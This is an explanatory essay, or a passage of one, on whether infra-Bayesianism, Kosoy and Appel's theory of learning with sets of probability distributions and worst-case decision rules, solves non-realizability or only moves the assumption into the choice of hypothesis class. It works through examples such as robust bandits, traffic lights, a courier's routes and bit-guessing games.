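# Does infra-Bayesianism solve non-realizability, or move it into the choice of hypothesis sets?

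## Non-realizability and the infra-Bayesian proposal

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose surroundings are too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such probability assignments. It can specify one regularity and leave everything else open, and the agent rates each course of action by the worst result the set allows. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory in August 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a post on the forum LessWrong that Appel wrote up under the name Diffractor. Both were working on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, and they wanted theorems about how a learning agent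 behaves in a world it cannot fully model.

Infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve the problem of non-realizability. Explaining this problem requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards.

### Environments, policies and regret

An agent acts, receives an observation, acts again, and so on. An environment is a rule that gives a probability distribution over the next observation for every possible history of actions and observations up to the agent's latest action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a distribution over actions, after every history. A reward function, which the agent knows in advance, scores what happens.

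The agent does not know which environment it is in. Its hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses about its environment that it can consider, and in classical theory each hypothesis is a complete environment. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any observations. Bayes' rule then shifts probability toward the hypotheses that made what the agent observed more likely.

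Regret measures how much reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment. It is the expected total reward of the best policy for that environment minus the expected total reward of the agent's own policy. Some regret is unavoidable because exploring takes time, so theorists look at regret per round. A class of environments is learnable if some agent's regret per round goes to zero in every environment in the class. David Matolcsi's 2023 post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives bandits as the standard example. A bandit is a repeated choice among "arms", as on a row of slot machines, where the odds in each round depend only on the arm the agent pulls. The agent pulls the arm with the best average so far and tries the others more and more rarely. In the long run, the averages approach the arms' true expected rewards, and the agent loses almost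 no reward per round to exploration.

Some classes are not learnable because they contain traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences that no learner can safely test. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the class holds two environments. In the first, going left on the first move brings a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and going right brings 0 forever. In the second, these rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability p has an average regret of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so it loses at least half of the available reward in at least one of them. Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to handle traps. Both theories cover only learnable classes, and the dispute over infra-Bayesianism concerns only those classes.

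A learning problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class describes the true environment exactly. Many positive results about Bayesian learning depend on this assumption. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member some weight, then the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior learns the class. The Blackwell–Dubins merging-of-opinions theorem, which Brittany Gelb cites in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, is a similar result for prediction. If the true environment has positive prior probability, the agent's forecasts of what will happen under the policy it is following converge to the true probabilities. Neither result covers an environment outside the class.

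### Why the true environment is missing from the class

The plainest reason realizability fails is that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal learner, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, is like Alexei. It meets the realizability condition by considering every computable environment, which it can do because it is itself uncomputable and so bigger than anything it has to learn about.

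Emmy's world also contains Emmy, so an exact description of it would have to include the computation she carries out when she learns. Kosoy argued on the podcast AXRP in March 2021 that a learner has to work with all the hypotheses in its class, so running the learner takes more computation than evaluating any one of them, and none of them can include the learner itself.

There is also a logical obstacle, which more memory would not remove. Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses included an exact prediction of the agent's next action, and the agent could read that prediction. The agent could then follow a policy of looking up the prediction and doing something else, which would make the prediction false. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still being built, when the construction crew will see the map and build the road to contradict it. The same problem arises when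 other agents predict what this agent will do.

A commenter on Gelb's post offered a counterexample to the size argument, in which a learner can identify a hypothesis that it could never simulate. In the example, a machine labels graphs with numbers. Under one hypothesis, the label is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and under the other, it is the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both quantities are very hard to compute in general, but a learner that can choose the graphs can tell the hypotheses apart with one query. It submits a graph of n points in which every pair is connected, and the answer is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

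A reply in the same thread grants this but calls it mostly immaterial. The reply considers it extremely implausible that somebody could, without already knowing the universe, write down a class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right, though it is a judgement and not a theorem. Demski and Garrabrant leave open a similar possibility, that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. However, to update on an observation, a Bayesian has to know what probability a hypothesis gives to it.

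### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

An agent with a wrong hypothesis class may never settle on any hypothesis, not even the one closest to the truth, so we can't assume that a wrong class does little harm.

Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 2/3 and that it is 1/3. The agent starts with even odds between them. A head is twice as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. After any number of tosses, those odds are therefore 2 to the power of (heads minus tails).

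With a fair coin, heads minus tails is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal chance at each toss. Its typical distance from zero grows as the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses that distance is 10, which means ten doublings of the odds, or 1024 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. A split of 55 heads and 45 tails is enough to produce those odds, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, occurs in more than a third of all runs. After 10,000 tosses the typical distance is 100, which gives odds of about 10^30 to 1, and the tosses might be 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails. The agent grows surer that the coin is heavily biased even as the share of heads approaches one half. Because the random walk returns to zero infinitely often, the agent will also switch infinitely often between being sure of one false hypothesis and being just as sure of the opposite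 one.

This costs the agent money. Suppose that before each toss a bookmaker offers one ticket that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $1 on tails, at 60 cents each. Once the posterior odds exceed 4 to 1 in either direction, the agent values its favoured ticket at more than 60 cents and buys it, although the ticket is worth only 50 cents. In the long run the odds are that extreme nearly all the time, so the agent loses about 10 cents a toss to a bookmaker who knows only that the coin is fair, and its average regret does not go to zero.

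The example is partly rigged, because it has only two point hypotheses and the truth lies exactly halfway between them. In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Autzen (2017) discusses a richer version in which the agent gives probability one half to "biased toward heads", with every bias above 1/2 equally likely, and one half to "biased toward tails", with every bias below 1/2 equally likely. This leaves out only exact fairness. As the tosses of a fair coin accumulate, the probability this agent gives to "biased toward heads" still does not approach one half. In the limit it behaves like a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so even after many tosses there is about a one-in-ten chance that it exceeds 0.9. However, the agent's beliefs about the numerical bias do concentrate around 1/2, so anyone who also checks those can see that something is wrong with the choice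 between the two models. An agent with only the hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3 has no separate beliefs about the bias to check.

Widening the class to every possible bias fixes the fair-coin case but not other failures. Gelb considers an agent that treats the tosses as independent with an unknown bias, and starts with a uniform prior over that bias. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the agent's forecast converges to 1/2, which is wrong but a sensible approximation. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast keeps oscillating. At the end of each run, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome it has just been seeing, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other outcome.

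A Bayesian agent keeps some guarantees even when the true environment is outside its hypothesis class. Demski and Garrabrant point out that its cumulative prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, never exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by more than a fixed amount set by the prior. For the agent with two coin hypotheses, that amount is one bit, so the agent predicts nearly as well as the better of the two. But both hypotheses predict badly, and the bound doesn't cover actions. The known results about how well AIXI acts also assume realizability.

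Learning theorists usually respond to non-realizability with agnostic learning, in which the learner assumes nothing about the environment and aims to perform nearly as well as the best member of a fixed set of predictors or policies. This works well for some prediction problems, but in reinforcement learning it usually takes an infeasible amount of data, according to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026). Infra-Bayesianism still assumes that the class contains a true hypothesis, but changes what counts as a hypothesis.

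### Hypotheses that leave things open

The standard illustration is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. A person who noticed the pattern could predict the even-numbered bits without any theory of the odd ones. A Bayesian hypothesis must also cover the odd-numbered bits, because it has to assign a probability to every finite string.

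Infra-Bayesianism represents the pattern as a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of any two of its distributions, such as the one produced by tossing a coin to choose between them. Closed means that it contains its limit points. For a single uncertain bit, a credal set is an interval, such as "the probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.45". For the endless sequence, it is the set of all distributions under which the even bits are 0 with probability one. This set includes distributions in which the odd bits are fair coin tosses, the digits of pi, or the output of a rule that no computer could evaluate.

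Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Kosoy why an agent couldn't take an average over the set and remain Bayesian. She answered that any average is again a single distribution, with definite predictions about the odd bits, and that it has to be simple enough for the agent to compute. Bayesian agents, she said, have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They give this belief probability one, and it is false. A credal set lets an agent commit to the simple part of the world and make no claim about the rest.

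The even-bits example is weaker evidence against Bayesian methods than it looks. Matolcsi reports a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Solomonoff induction learns to predict the even bits, whatever the odd bits do. Solomonoff induction is the idealised Bayesian method that weighs all computable sequences by their simplicity. It is an open question whether it still succeeds when the even bits are slightly noisy. Matolcsi objects that the theorem should never have been hard to prove. In infra-Bayesianism, the pattern in the even bits is itself one of the hypotheses.

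An agent's hypotheses must also cover how the environment responds to its actions. A partial hypothesis assigns a credal set, instead of one distribution, to each action or policy. The founding post called such objects belief functions, and later texts call them laws. Matolcsi's example is that touching the hot stove burns your hand. Under every distribution this hypothesis allows for "touch the stove," you burn your hand, and the hypothesis constrains nothing else. A partial hypothesis is true if its credal sets contain what the environment does. Many partial hypotheses can be true of the same world, some much more informative than others.

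### Murphy and the worst case

The agent assigns no probabilities to the different members of a credal set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Without a single distribution, the agent can't compute an expected reward in the usual way. Infra-Bayesianism uses the maximin rule, under which the agent finds the lowest expected reward each policy would give under any distribution in the credal set, then chooses the policy for which this figure is highest. Diffractor uses the name Murphy for an imaginary adversary who picks the worst case. Murphy knows the agent's policy and may choose any distribution that the partial hypothesis allows. The calculation can be useful even if the world isn't hostile, because if the partial hypothesis is true, the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case figure.

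Suppose that before each bit the agent may guess 0, guess 1 or pass. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1 and a pass earns nothing. Before an even bit, guessing 0 earns 1 point under every distribution in the set. Before an odd bit, Murphy can make either guess wrong, so passing is best. The agent therefore guesses 0 on the even bits and passes on the odd ones, averaging half a point per bit no matter what produces the odd bits.

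The cleanest formal setting is the robust bandit, which Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced in a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Each arm has a fixed credal set of outcomes, which the learner does not know. The learner does know a class of hypotheses, each of which gives a credal set for every arm, and one of them is true. In every round the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks a distribution P from the true credal set for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome y that follows P and collects the reward r(x, y). Under a hypothesis h, the value of an arm is its minimum expected reward:

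v(x) = the minimum of E[r(x, y)] over all distributions P in h(x), where y follows P.

Suppose one arm pays $1 with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45, and another pays $1 with a probability of exactly 0.35. Their worst-case expected payoffs are 30 and 35 cents, so maximin picks the second arm, although the first might pay more on average.

Regret keeps its form and gets a new benchmark. Write V for the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis. The regret after T rounds is then

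T × V − the learner's expected total reward.

The learner thus competes with someone who knows the true partial hypothesis but not what the adversary will choose. Kosoy and Pathak note that this standard is easier than the usual one, the best fixed choice in hindsight. Regret can be negative when the adversary does not choose the worst case. As usual, a class of partial hypotheses is learnable if some learner's average regret, now measured against the new benchmark, goes to zero under every hypothesis in the class. The agent may also hold an ordinary prior over partial hypotheses, so that it weighs the sets by probability and assumes the worst only within each set.

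Suppose the agent betting on the fair coin has a single partial hypothesis, that the probability of heads is between 1/3 and 2/3. In the worst case, a heads ticket is worth 33 cents, and so is a tails ticket. The agent refuses both at 60 cents and loses nothing, which is the best anyone can do against that bookmaker. But if its class had instead held two narrower hypotheses, one with the probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.4 and the other with it between 0.6 and 0.7, the guarantee would not cover a fair coin, because a fair coin fits neither.

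### Where the proposal came from

Diffractor credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and says he himself wrote everything up and filled out the sketched proofs. The work began as a plan to tidy up Kosoy's earlier posts on "incomplete models" and took five months. Kosoy was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the theory of AI alignment.

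Infra-Bayesianism builds on older ideas. Kosoy and Pathak trace the term "credal set" to the philosopher Isaac Levi, and the general theory of imprecise probability built around such sets to the statistician Peter Walley. Maximin over a set of distributions was also a known decision rule, with axioms to support it. Kosoy said on AXRP that she knew imprecise probability only vaguely when she had the idea, and that the main novelty was the link to reinforcement learning. The founding posts also generalised credal sets to infradistributions, because plain credal sets do not give a consistent way to update on new observations. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* says that infradistributions generalise credal sets as credal sets generalise probability distributions.

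The vacuous partial hypothesis is always available and true of any world because it allows every distribution, but it guarantees nothing useful. Infra-Bayesianism therefore needs a class that contains a true partial hypothesis informative enough to act on, though the class need not contain the true environment. Does that solve non-realizability, or move the problem into the choice of which sets of distributions the agent considers?

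## The case that infra-Bayesianism solves the problem

Supporters of infra-Bayesianism argue that it solves non-realizability because an agent can benefit from a regularity it has found without describing the rest of the world. A household robot can learn fairly exact probabilities for how its arm moves and how a cup slides across a table, but not for how the people in the house behave, which may depend on what the robot did last week. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use this example to argue that partial hypotheses may be much easier to specify and learn than a full model of the same environment. A hypothesis about the arm and the cup can be small and exactly true even if no hypothesis the robot could hold describes the whole household.

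### The guarantee

The formal version of this argument is a bound on regret in a robust bandit. Kosoy and Pathak write the regret over T rounds as

R_T = T · V* − E[r(x_1, y_1) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

Here x_t and y_t are the arm and the outcome in round t, and V* is the worst-case value of the best arm under the true partial hypothesis. E is the expected value over the random choices of the learner and the adversary and the randomness in the outcomes.

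Dividing by T and rearranging shows that the learner's average expected reward is V* − R_T/T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the shortfall R_T/T approaches zero as T grows. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret never exceeds 10√T. The learner's average expected reward is then at most 0.1 below V* after 10,000 rounds, and at most 0.01 below it after a million.

The true environment affects this formula only through the rewards. Appel and Kosoy call an environment consistent with a partial hypothesis if, after every history and for every action, the distribution of the next observation lies in the credal set for that action. A regret bound must hold in the worst environment consistent with the hypothesis. Such an environment may change from day to day and react to everything the learner has done.

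### Two kinds of learnable class

Such a bound is useful only if some learner achieves it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that every class of robust bandits (which it calls infra-bandits) is learnable if there are finitely many arms. The learner uses the same strategy as for ordinary bandits. It plays the arm with the best average so far and tries the others more and more rarely, but never stops trying them.

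The best arm under the true hypothesis, x*, has an expected reward of at least V* on each pull, whatever Murphy does within the credal sets. The learner pulls x* infinitely often, so in the long run its average reward is at least about V*, and any arm the learner prefers to x* must have an average at least as high. Exploration takes up a vanishing share of the rounds.

Murphy knows the learner's policy and may try to deceive it. Suppose V* is 0.5, and Murphy makes a bad arm give a reward of 1 for a thousand rounds and 0 after that. The learner stays with the arm until the arm's average reward falls to 0.5, which takes another thousand rounds. The deception has therefore not pushed the learner's average over those two thousand rounds below V*.

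The learner in this proof never uses its hypotheses. It achieves the best worst-case value for the arms' actual credal sets, whether or not its hypothesis class includes them. With only a few arms, the learner therefore meets this benchmark without anyone having to choose the right hypotheses. This is hardly an achievement of infra-Bayesianism, though, because existing methods for adversarial bandits can handle a bounded number of arms, as Kosoy notes.

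Hypotheses start to matter when the agent has too many arms to try, or when the useful pattern extends over time. In the bit-guessing game where every even-numbered bit is 0, a bandit hypothesis has to allow the same outcomes in every round. The arm "guess 0" then has a worst-case value of −1, because the bit can be 1 on some rounds, and the best guarantee is the 0 points from passing every time. The agent can get the half point per bit that the pattern allows only if its hypothesis distinguishes odd positions from even ones.

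Infra-POMDPs can do this. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a standard model in which the world is in one of a set of hidden states. The agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent sees an observation that depends on the state. In an infra-POMDP, the action and the current state instead determine a credal set of distributions over the next state, and Murphy picks one of them. An infra-POMDP is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that gets it from the first to the second with probability one, whatever Murphy does. According to *Performance guarantees*, every class of finite-state communicating infra-POMDPs is learnable, just as every class of ordinary finite-state communicating POMDPs is.

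The condition is meant to exclude traps, since an agent that can always get back to where it was can recover from any experiment. Taken literally, however, it also excludes the even-bits pattern, because a model of that pattern needs a state for "odd position, bit 1", and no policy can force Murphy to produce a 1. The post treats similar bit patterns as communicating, so the intended condition is presumably weaker, such as that the agent can always return to the starting state. The post credits the theorem to Kosoy without giving a proof, so this result is less well supported than the one for bandits. The theorem also gives no learning rate.

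### Traffic lights and infinitely many arms

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) gives a rate for problems with infinitely many arms. One of its examples is a small town where residents of neighbourhood A drive to the beach or to the cinema. A third road, from D to E, crosses the beach road at one intersection and the cinema road at another. Each day a planner sets how long each traffic light stays red and green, then counts the trips. The reward is minus the drivers' total waiting time.

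The expected number of trips from D to E and the expected number of leisure trips from A are both constants that the planner doesn't know. How the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights. A partial hypothesis fixes the two constants and leaves this division open.

Suppose the lights at the beach intersection are red for the leisure drivers for 60 seconds and green for 60. A leisure driver there meets a red light half the time and then waits 30 seconds on average, so the average wait is 15 seconds. Suppose the leisure drivers at the cinema intersection have 30 seconds of red and 90 of green, so they wait about 4 seconds on average, while the D–E drivers there wait about 34. In the worst case, all the leisure traffic goes to the beach, and no leisure driver benefits from the short red light at the cinema. Changing the cinema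 lights to 60 and 60 leaves the leisure drivers' worst-case average wait at 15 seconds and cuts the D–E drivers' wait there from 34 seconds to 15. A planner who knew both constants would find a balanced setting like this, and the regret bound guarantees that a learner does nearly as well in the long run.

Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply to the town's problem. The planner can't treat the problem as a stochastic bandit, because the division of traffic follows no fixed distribution. Methods for adversarial bandits need either a limited number of arms or rewards that vary smoothly between arms, but drivers might change their behaviour abruptly when a light passes some threshold.

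With infinitely many arms, some structure is unavoidable. If the class had one hypothesis per arm, each guaranteeing a good reward on that arm and leaving all the others unconstrained, the learner would have to try the arms one by one and might never reach the good one. Kosoy therefore assumes a linear structure, in which:

- A hypothesis constrains only the expected outcome of each arm. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because an outcome can include the square and higher powers of a measured quantity, and a constraint on their averages limits the spread as well as the mean.
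- The constraints are linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.7". Inequalities don't qualify. Kosoy remarks that simple examples where each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and can't change faster than the outcome does. Convexity ensures that the worst case depends only on expected outcomes. A reward that is not convex can be replaced by a lower one that is.
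- The equations depend linearly on the unknown parameters that distinguish one hypothesis from another.

The algorithm, called IUCB, adapts the upper-confidence-bound methods for ordinary bandits, which act on the most favourable hypothesis that the observations have not ruled out. The same reasoning works for partial hypotheses. With high probability the true hypothesis is not ruled out, so the most favourable remaining hypothesis has a value of at least V*. If the best arm under that hypothesis gives an average reward at least as high as this value, the learner loses nothing relative to V*. If the average reward is lower, the average outcome must have violated the hypothesis's equations, and the learner can discard the hypothesis.

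Up to logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

Z² · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(W · T),

in the form in which Appel and Kosoy restate it. Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of equations, two in the town. The number of arms doesn't appear. R acts like a condition number, a measure of how much a calculation magnifies small errors in its inputs.

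The factor called sine measures the angle at which the constraints cut the set of possible outcomes. If the possible outcomes form a disc and a hypothesis restricts them to a line, the permitted outcomes are the part of the line inside the disc. When the line passes through the middle, a small error in its position hardly changes that part. When the line only touches the edge, the same error changes it much more. On a disc of radius 1, moving a tangent line inward by 0.0001 turns a single permitted point into a segment that extends 0.014 to either side. A learner that has located the constraint precisely may still be far off about the worst outcome the constraint allows, so the bound becomes useless as sine approaches zero.

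Kosoy's 2024 preprint of the paper has lower bounds showing that regret must depend on sine, R and Z, so these geometric conditions aren't just artefacts of the proof. The √T growth is also the best possible. As Kosoy and Pathak observe, an ordinary linear bandit is a special case in which the hypothesis fixes each arm's expected reward. The adversary can imitate the ordinary bandit in every round, and no algorithm can beat √T there. So in this setting, leaving part of the world open doesn't make regret grow any faster with T than it would with complete hypotheses.

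### Which classes are learnable in general

Appel and Kosoy, in a paper presented at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, drop the linear structure and ask what makes a class of partial hypotheses learnable at all. In each round the agent picks an action, receives an observation and calculates a reward between 0 and 1. An action can also be a policy for a whole episode, such as one game or delivery run, and the observation is then the record of that episode. The framework therefore covers many reinforcement learning problems.

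The answer depends on the decision-estimation coefficient, which earlier theorists had defined for complete hypotheses. Suppose the learner has an estimate of how the environment behaves. Some hypotheses predict almost the same observations as the estimate for the actions the learner is about to take, so taking those actions won't reveal which is right. If one of these hypotheses is true, and a different action would earn much more reward under it, the learner loses that reward without discovering its mistake. The coefficient is the size of this loss, for hypotheses within about a distance ε of the estimate, when the learner randomizes its actions to minimize it.

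For partial hypotheses, the distance has to be one-sided. If the probability of rain is always between 0.4 and 0.5, it is also always between 0.3 and 0.6, so the distance from the narrow hypothesis to the wide one is zero. The distance from the wide hypothesis to the narrow one is positive, because the wide hypothesis allows a probability of 0.3 and the narrow one does not.

If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the learner can estimate well enough, then regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound. Together, these results determine which classes are learnable at a power-law rate, but not the rate itself. For a coefficient proportional to √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as T^(1/2), ignoring regret due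 to estimation error.

Unlike a complete hypothesis, an incomplete one can be true and still allow reward estimates that are always too high. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, and the arm in fact gives 0.8. A learner that keeps predicting 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high every time. Appel and Kosoy's estimator deals with this by running an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast whenever the forecast conflicts with that hypothesis. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when forecasts of the reward are too high. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can end up with more than that total, so the forecasts can't go on conflicting with a true hypothesis or overestimating the reward forever.

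For a finite class of n hypotheses, the total squared error relative to a true one is at most ln(2n/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, that is about 19, however many rounds the learner plays. With a trillion hypotheses it is about 33. Appel and Kosoy note that this is close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating on complete hypotheses. An agent that is unsure which regularities hold can therefore consider a great many candidates while adding little estimation error, which considerably strengthens the case for infra-Bayesianism. A larger class may still have a larger decision-estimation coefficient, and the bound doesn't cover computing time.

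The main application to reinforcement learning is the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent can see the current state and each action leads to a credal set of next states and rewards. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, and starts afresh in every episode, so no mistake lasts beyond the end of one. Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of the order of

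H · √(S³ · A · T),

again up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, grew as T^(2/3). The new one assumes that the total reward of an episode is suitably limited: the environment must have some permitted behaviour under which no policy can expect more than 1 point from any stage onward. The guarantee arrives slowly, however. With ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound falls to a tenth of a point per episode only after about 40 million episodes.

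Judging a learner against the worst-case value is an advantage because this benchmark is easier to meet than the best policy in hindsight. Tian and colleagues found a family of robust decision processes in which any learner's regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length. The same processes are learnable with a polynomial bound when regret is measured against the worst-case value.

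One step of the proof resembles the informal argument about regularities. Every robust decision process in the class has a much simpler surrogate. For each state and step of the episode, the surrogate has one recommended action and a single inequality that limits how badly this action can turn out, with every other action left unconstrained. If the original hypothesis is true, so is its surrogate, and a learner with low regret on the surrogate also has low regret on the original. The agent can therefore ignore everything about its environment except the facts its plan relies on.

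### Predicting without probabilities

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025; Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) studies the same idea for a learner that only makes predictions. Each hypothesis assigns every situation a set of possible labels, without probabilities. In a model of a moving car, the situation is the car's motion so far, and the set contains every next position that physics allows. The hypothesis leaves open which of these positions the driver will choose.

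The learner also answers with a set of labels, and it can make two kinds of mistake. It is overconfident if the set leaves out the label that occurs, and underconfident if the set includes a label that the true hypothesis excludes. Counting underconfidence as a mistake stops the learner from playing safe by listing every label. The task therefore tests whether a learner can extract all the predictive content of a partial hypothesis, whereas a robust bandit only tests whether it earns enough reward.

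For a finite set of labels, Kosoy proves that every class falls into one of three cases. Over N rounds, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or equals N. Two measures of how long an adversary can keep forcing mistakes determine the case. The Littlestone dimension, from the standard theory of online prediction, is the number of mistakes the adversary could force if the learner saw the whole permitted set after each round. The ambiguous Littlestone dimension accounts for the learner seeing only one label from the set. If the ambiguous dimension is finite, it equals the maximum number of mistakes. If only the ordinary dimension is finite, mistakes grow roughly as √N, and if neither is, the learner may be wrong in every round. Ordinary online prediction has only two cases, a constant number of mistakes or growth in proportion to N.

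The middle case arises in a simple example. The situations are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the labels are 0 and 1. Each hypothesis fixes the label of one number at 1 and allows either label for every other number. The learner doesn't know which number is fixed, so when a number has come up several times with label 1, the learner can't tell whether label 0 is impossible for that number or just hasn't occurred yet.

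Over 10,000 rounds, the learner can answer "0 or 1" for each number until that number has come up 100 times, always with a 1, and then switch to "1" for that number. It makes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes on the special number. It makes at most one overconfidence mistake on any other number, because that mistake shows the number is not special. Each overconfidence mistake requires 100 earlier appearances of the number, so there can be at most 100 of them. The total is at most 200 mistakes, or twice the square root of the number of rounds.

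For a finite class, the general bound in the middle case depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and on how complicated the permitted sets of labels are. All these bounds assume that every observed label fits the true hypothesis. Kosoy leaves out the case where some labels don't fit, and reports that preliminary attempts suggest the classical methods for it do not carry over. The theorem would no longer cover the car example if a faulty sensor gave a single physically impossible reading.

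### When no complete hypothesis is true

Suppose no complete hypothesis that the agent could hold matches the true environment, but the agent's class of partial hypotheses is learnable and some of them are true. The regret bound applies to each true hypothesis separately. As Appel and Kosoy point out, the agent's average reward will then be at least the highest worst-case value under any true hypothesis, up to an error that shrinks to zero over time.

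A courier chooses between a ring road and a tunnel every day and earns 1 point for arriving on time. One hypothesis is that the ring road gets the courier there on time with a probability of at least 0.6 on any day, whatever has happened before. Another is that the tunnel does so with a probability of at least 0.8. If both are true, a learner with low regret on the class will average at least about 0.8 points a day in the long run. It can do this without modeling the traffic or working out which of its hypotheses are true.

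The learner may never be able to identify the true hypothesis. If the adversary uses only some of the freedom that the true hypothesis allows, the observations will fit a narrower hypothesis equally well. Kosoy and Pathak regard this as harmless, because a learner doesn't need to know about possibilities that never occur.

The hypotheses have to hold in every round, not just on average. If the tunnel closes every Friday and is otherwise always clear, it gets the courier there on time on four working days out of five, but the second hypothesis is false because the probability on Fridays is zero. A correct description of this tunnel needs a hypothesis that depends on the day of the week. If the class includes such a hypothesis, the courier can use the tunnel from Monday to Thursday and the ring road on Friday, for a guaranteed average of (4 × 1 + 0.6)/5 = 0.92.

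The guarantee also extends only to the best value that a true hypothesis in the class offers. Suppose the tunnel is never closed and both of the original hypotheses are true, but the ring road is clear on 95% of days. The simple bandit learner that follows the best average would discover this, and the courier might too. But a learner that always took the tunnel and averaged 0.8 would still have no regret in the infra-Bayesian sense, although it would lose 0.15 points a day relative to the ring road. A guarantee of 0.95 would require the class to contain a true hypothesis with that value. If the vacuous hypothesis is the only true one in the class, V* is zero, and a courier who is late every day meets the guarantee.

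## The case that the problem has moved to the choice of hypotheses

The courier's guarantee depends on which hypotheses the class contains, and this is the basis of the main objection to infra-Bayesianism. A Bayesian agent's class must contain the true environment, while an infra-Bayesian agent's class must contain a true partial hypothesis. In both cases, a designer has to choose the class before the agent learns anything. On this view, the infra-Bayesian agent still depends on a realizability assumption, which has moved from full environments to partial hypotheses.

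The theorems bear this out. Kosoy and Pathak describe a learner with a known hypothesis class that "contains a ground truth hypothesis", although each hypothesis specifies the environment only partly. Their formal game begins when the adversary picks a hypothesis from the class, and from then on the adversary must stay within that hypothesis's credal sets. The resulting guarantee has the form

for every hypothesis h in the class, and every environment consistent with h: average reward ≥ V(h) − R_T/T,

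where V(h) is the best worst-case value under h. The classical guarantee has the same form, except that each h is a single environment. Neither covers an environment that fits no hypothesis in the class.

Work outside alignment theory that applies credal sets to statistical learning makes the same assumption. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) sketches an error bound for a learner that picks, from a finite class, the predictor with the fewest mistakes on its training data. The data come from one distribution in a credal set, and the bound is meant to limit the error under every distribution in the set. The bound requires some predictor in the class to make no mistakes under at least one of those distributions, which the paper calls "credal realisability".

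### A hypothesis that is always true

A designer can satisfy the infra-Bayesian assumption just by adding the vacuous hypothesis to the class. Every environment is consistent with it, so the class will always contain a true hypothesis.

But the guarantee from this hypothesis is empty, as it was for the courier who is late every day, because every learner meets the standard if any action might bring a reward of 0.

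In some problems the vacuous hypothesis guarantees slightly more than the worst possible reward. In the bit-guessing game, passing earns 0 points for certain and a wrong guess loses 1, so an agent with only this hypothesis would always pass. But an agent can work out that it should pass from the rules of the game, without learning anything about the bits.

Observations don't help such an agent either. Suppose it starts with the set of all distributions over sequences of coin tosses and updates each of them by Bayes' rule. After a hundred heads in a row, the set still contains a distribution under which the next toss is certain to be heads and another under which it is certain to be tails. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023), which applies credal sets to neural networks, discusses the criticism that set-based models of ignorance can be so wide that learning from data becomes impossible.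 It recommends "near-ignorance" sets instead of the set of all distributions.
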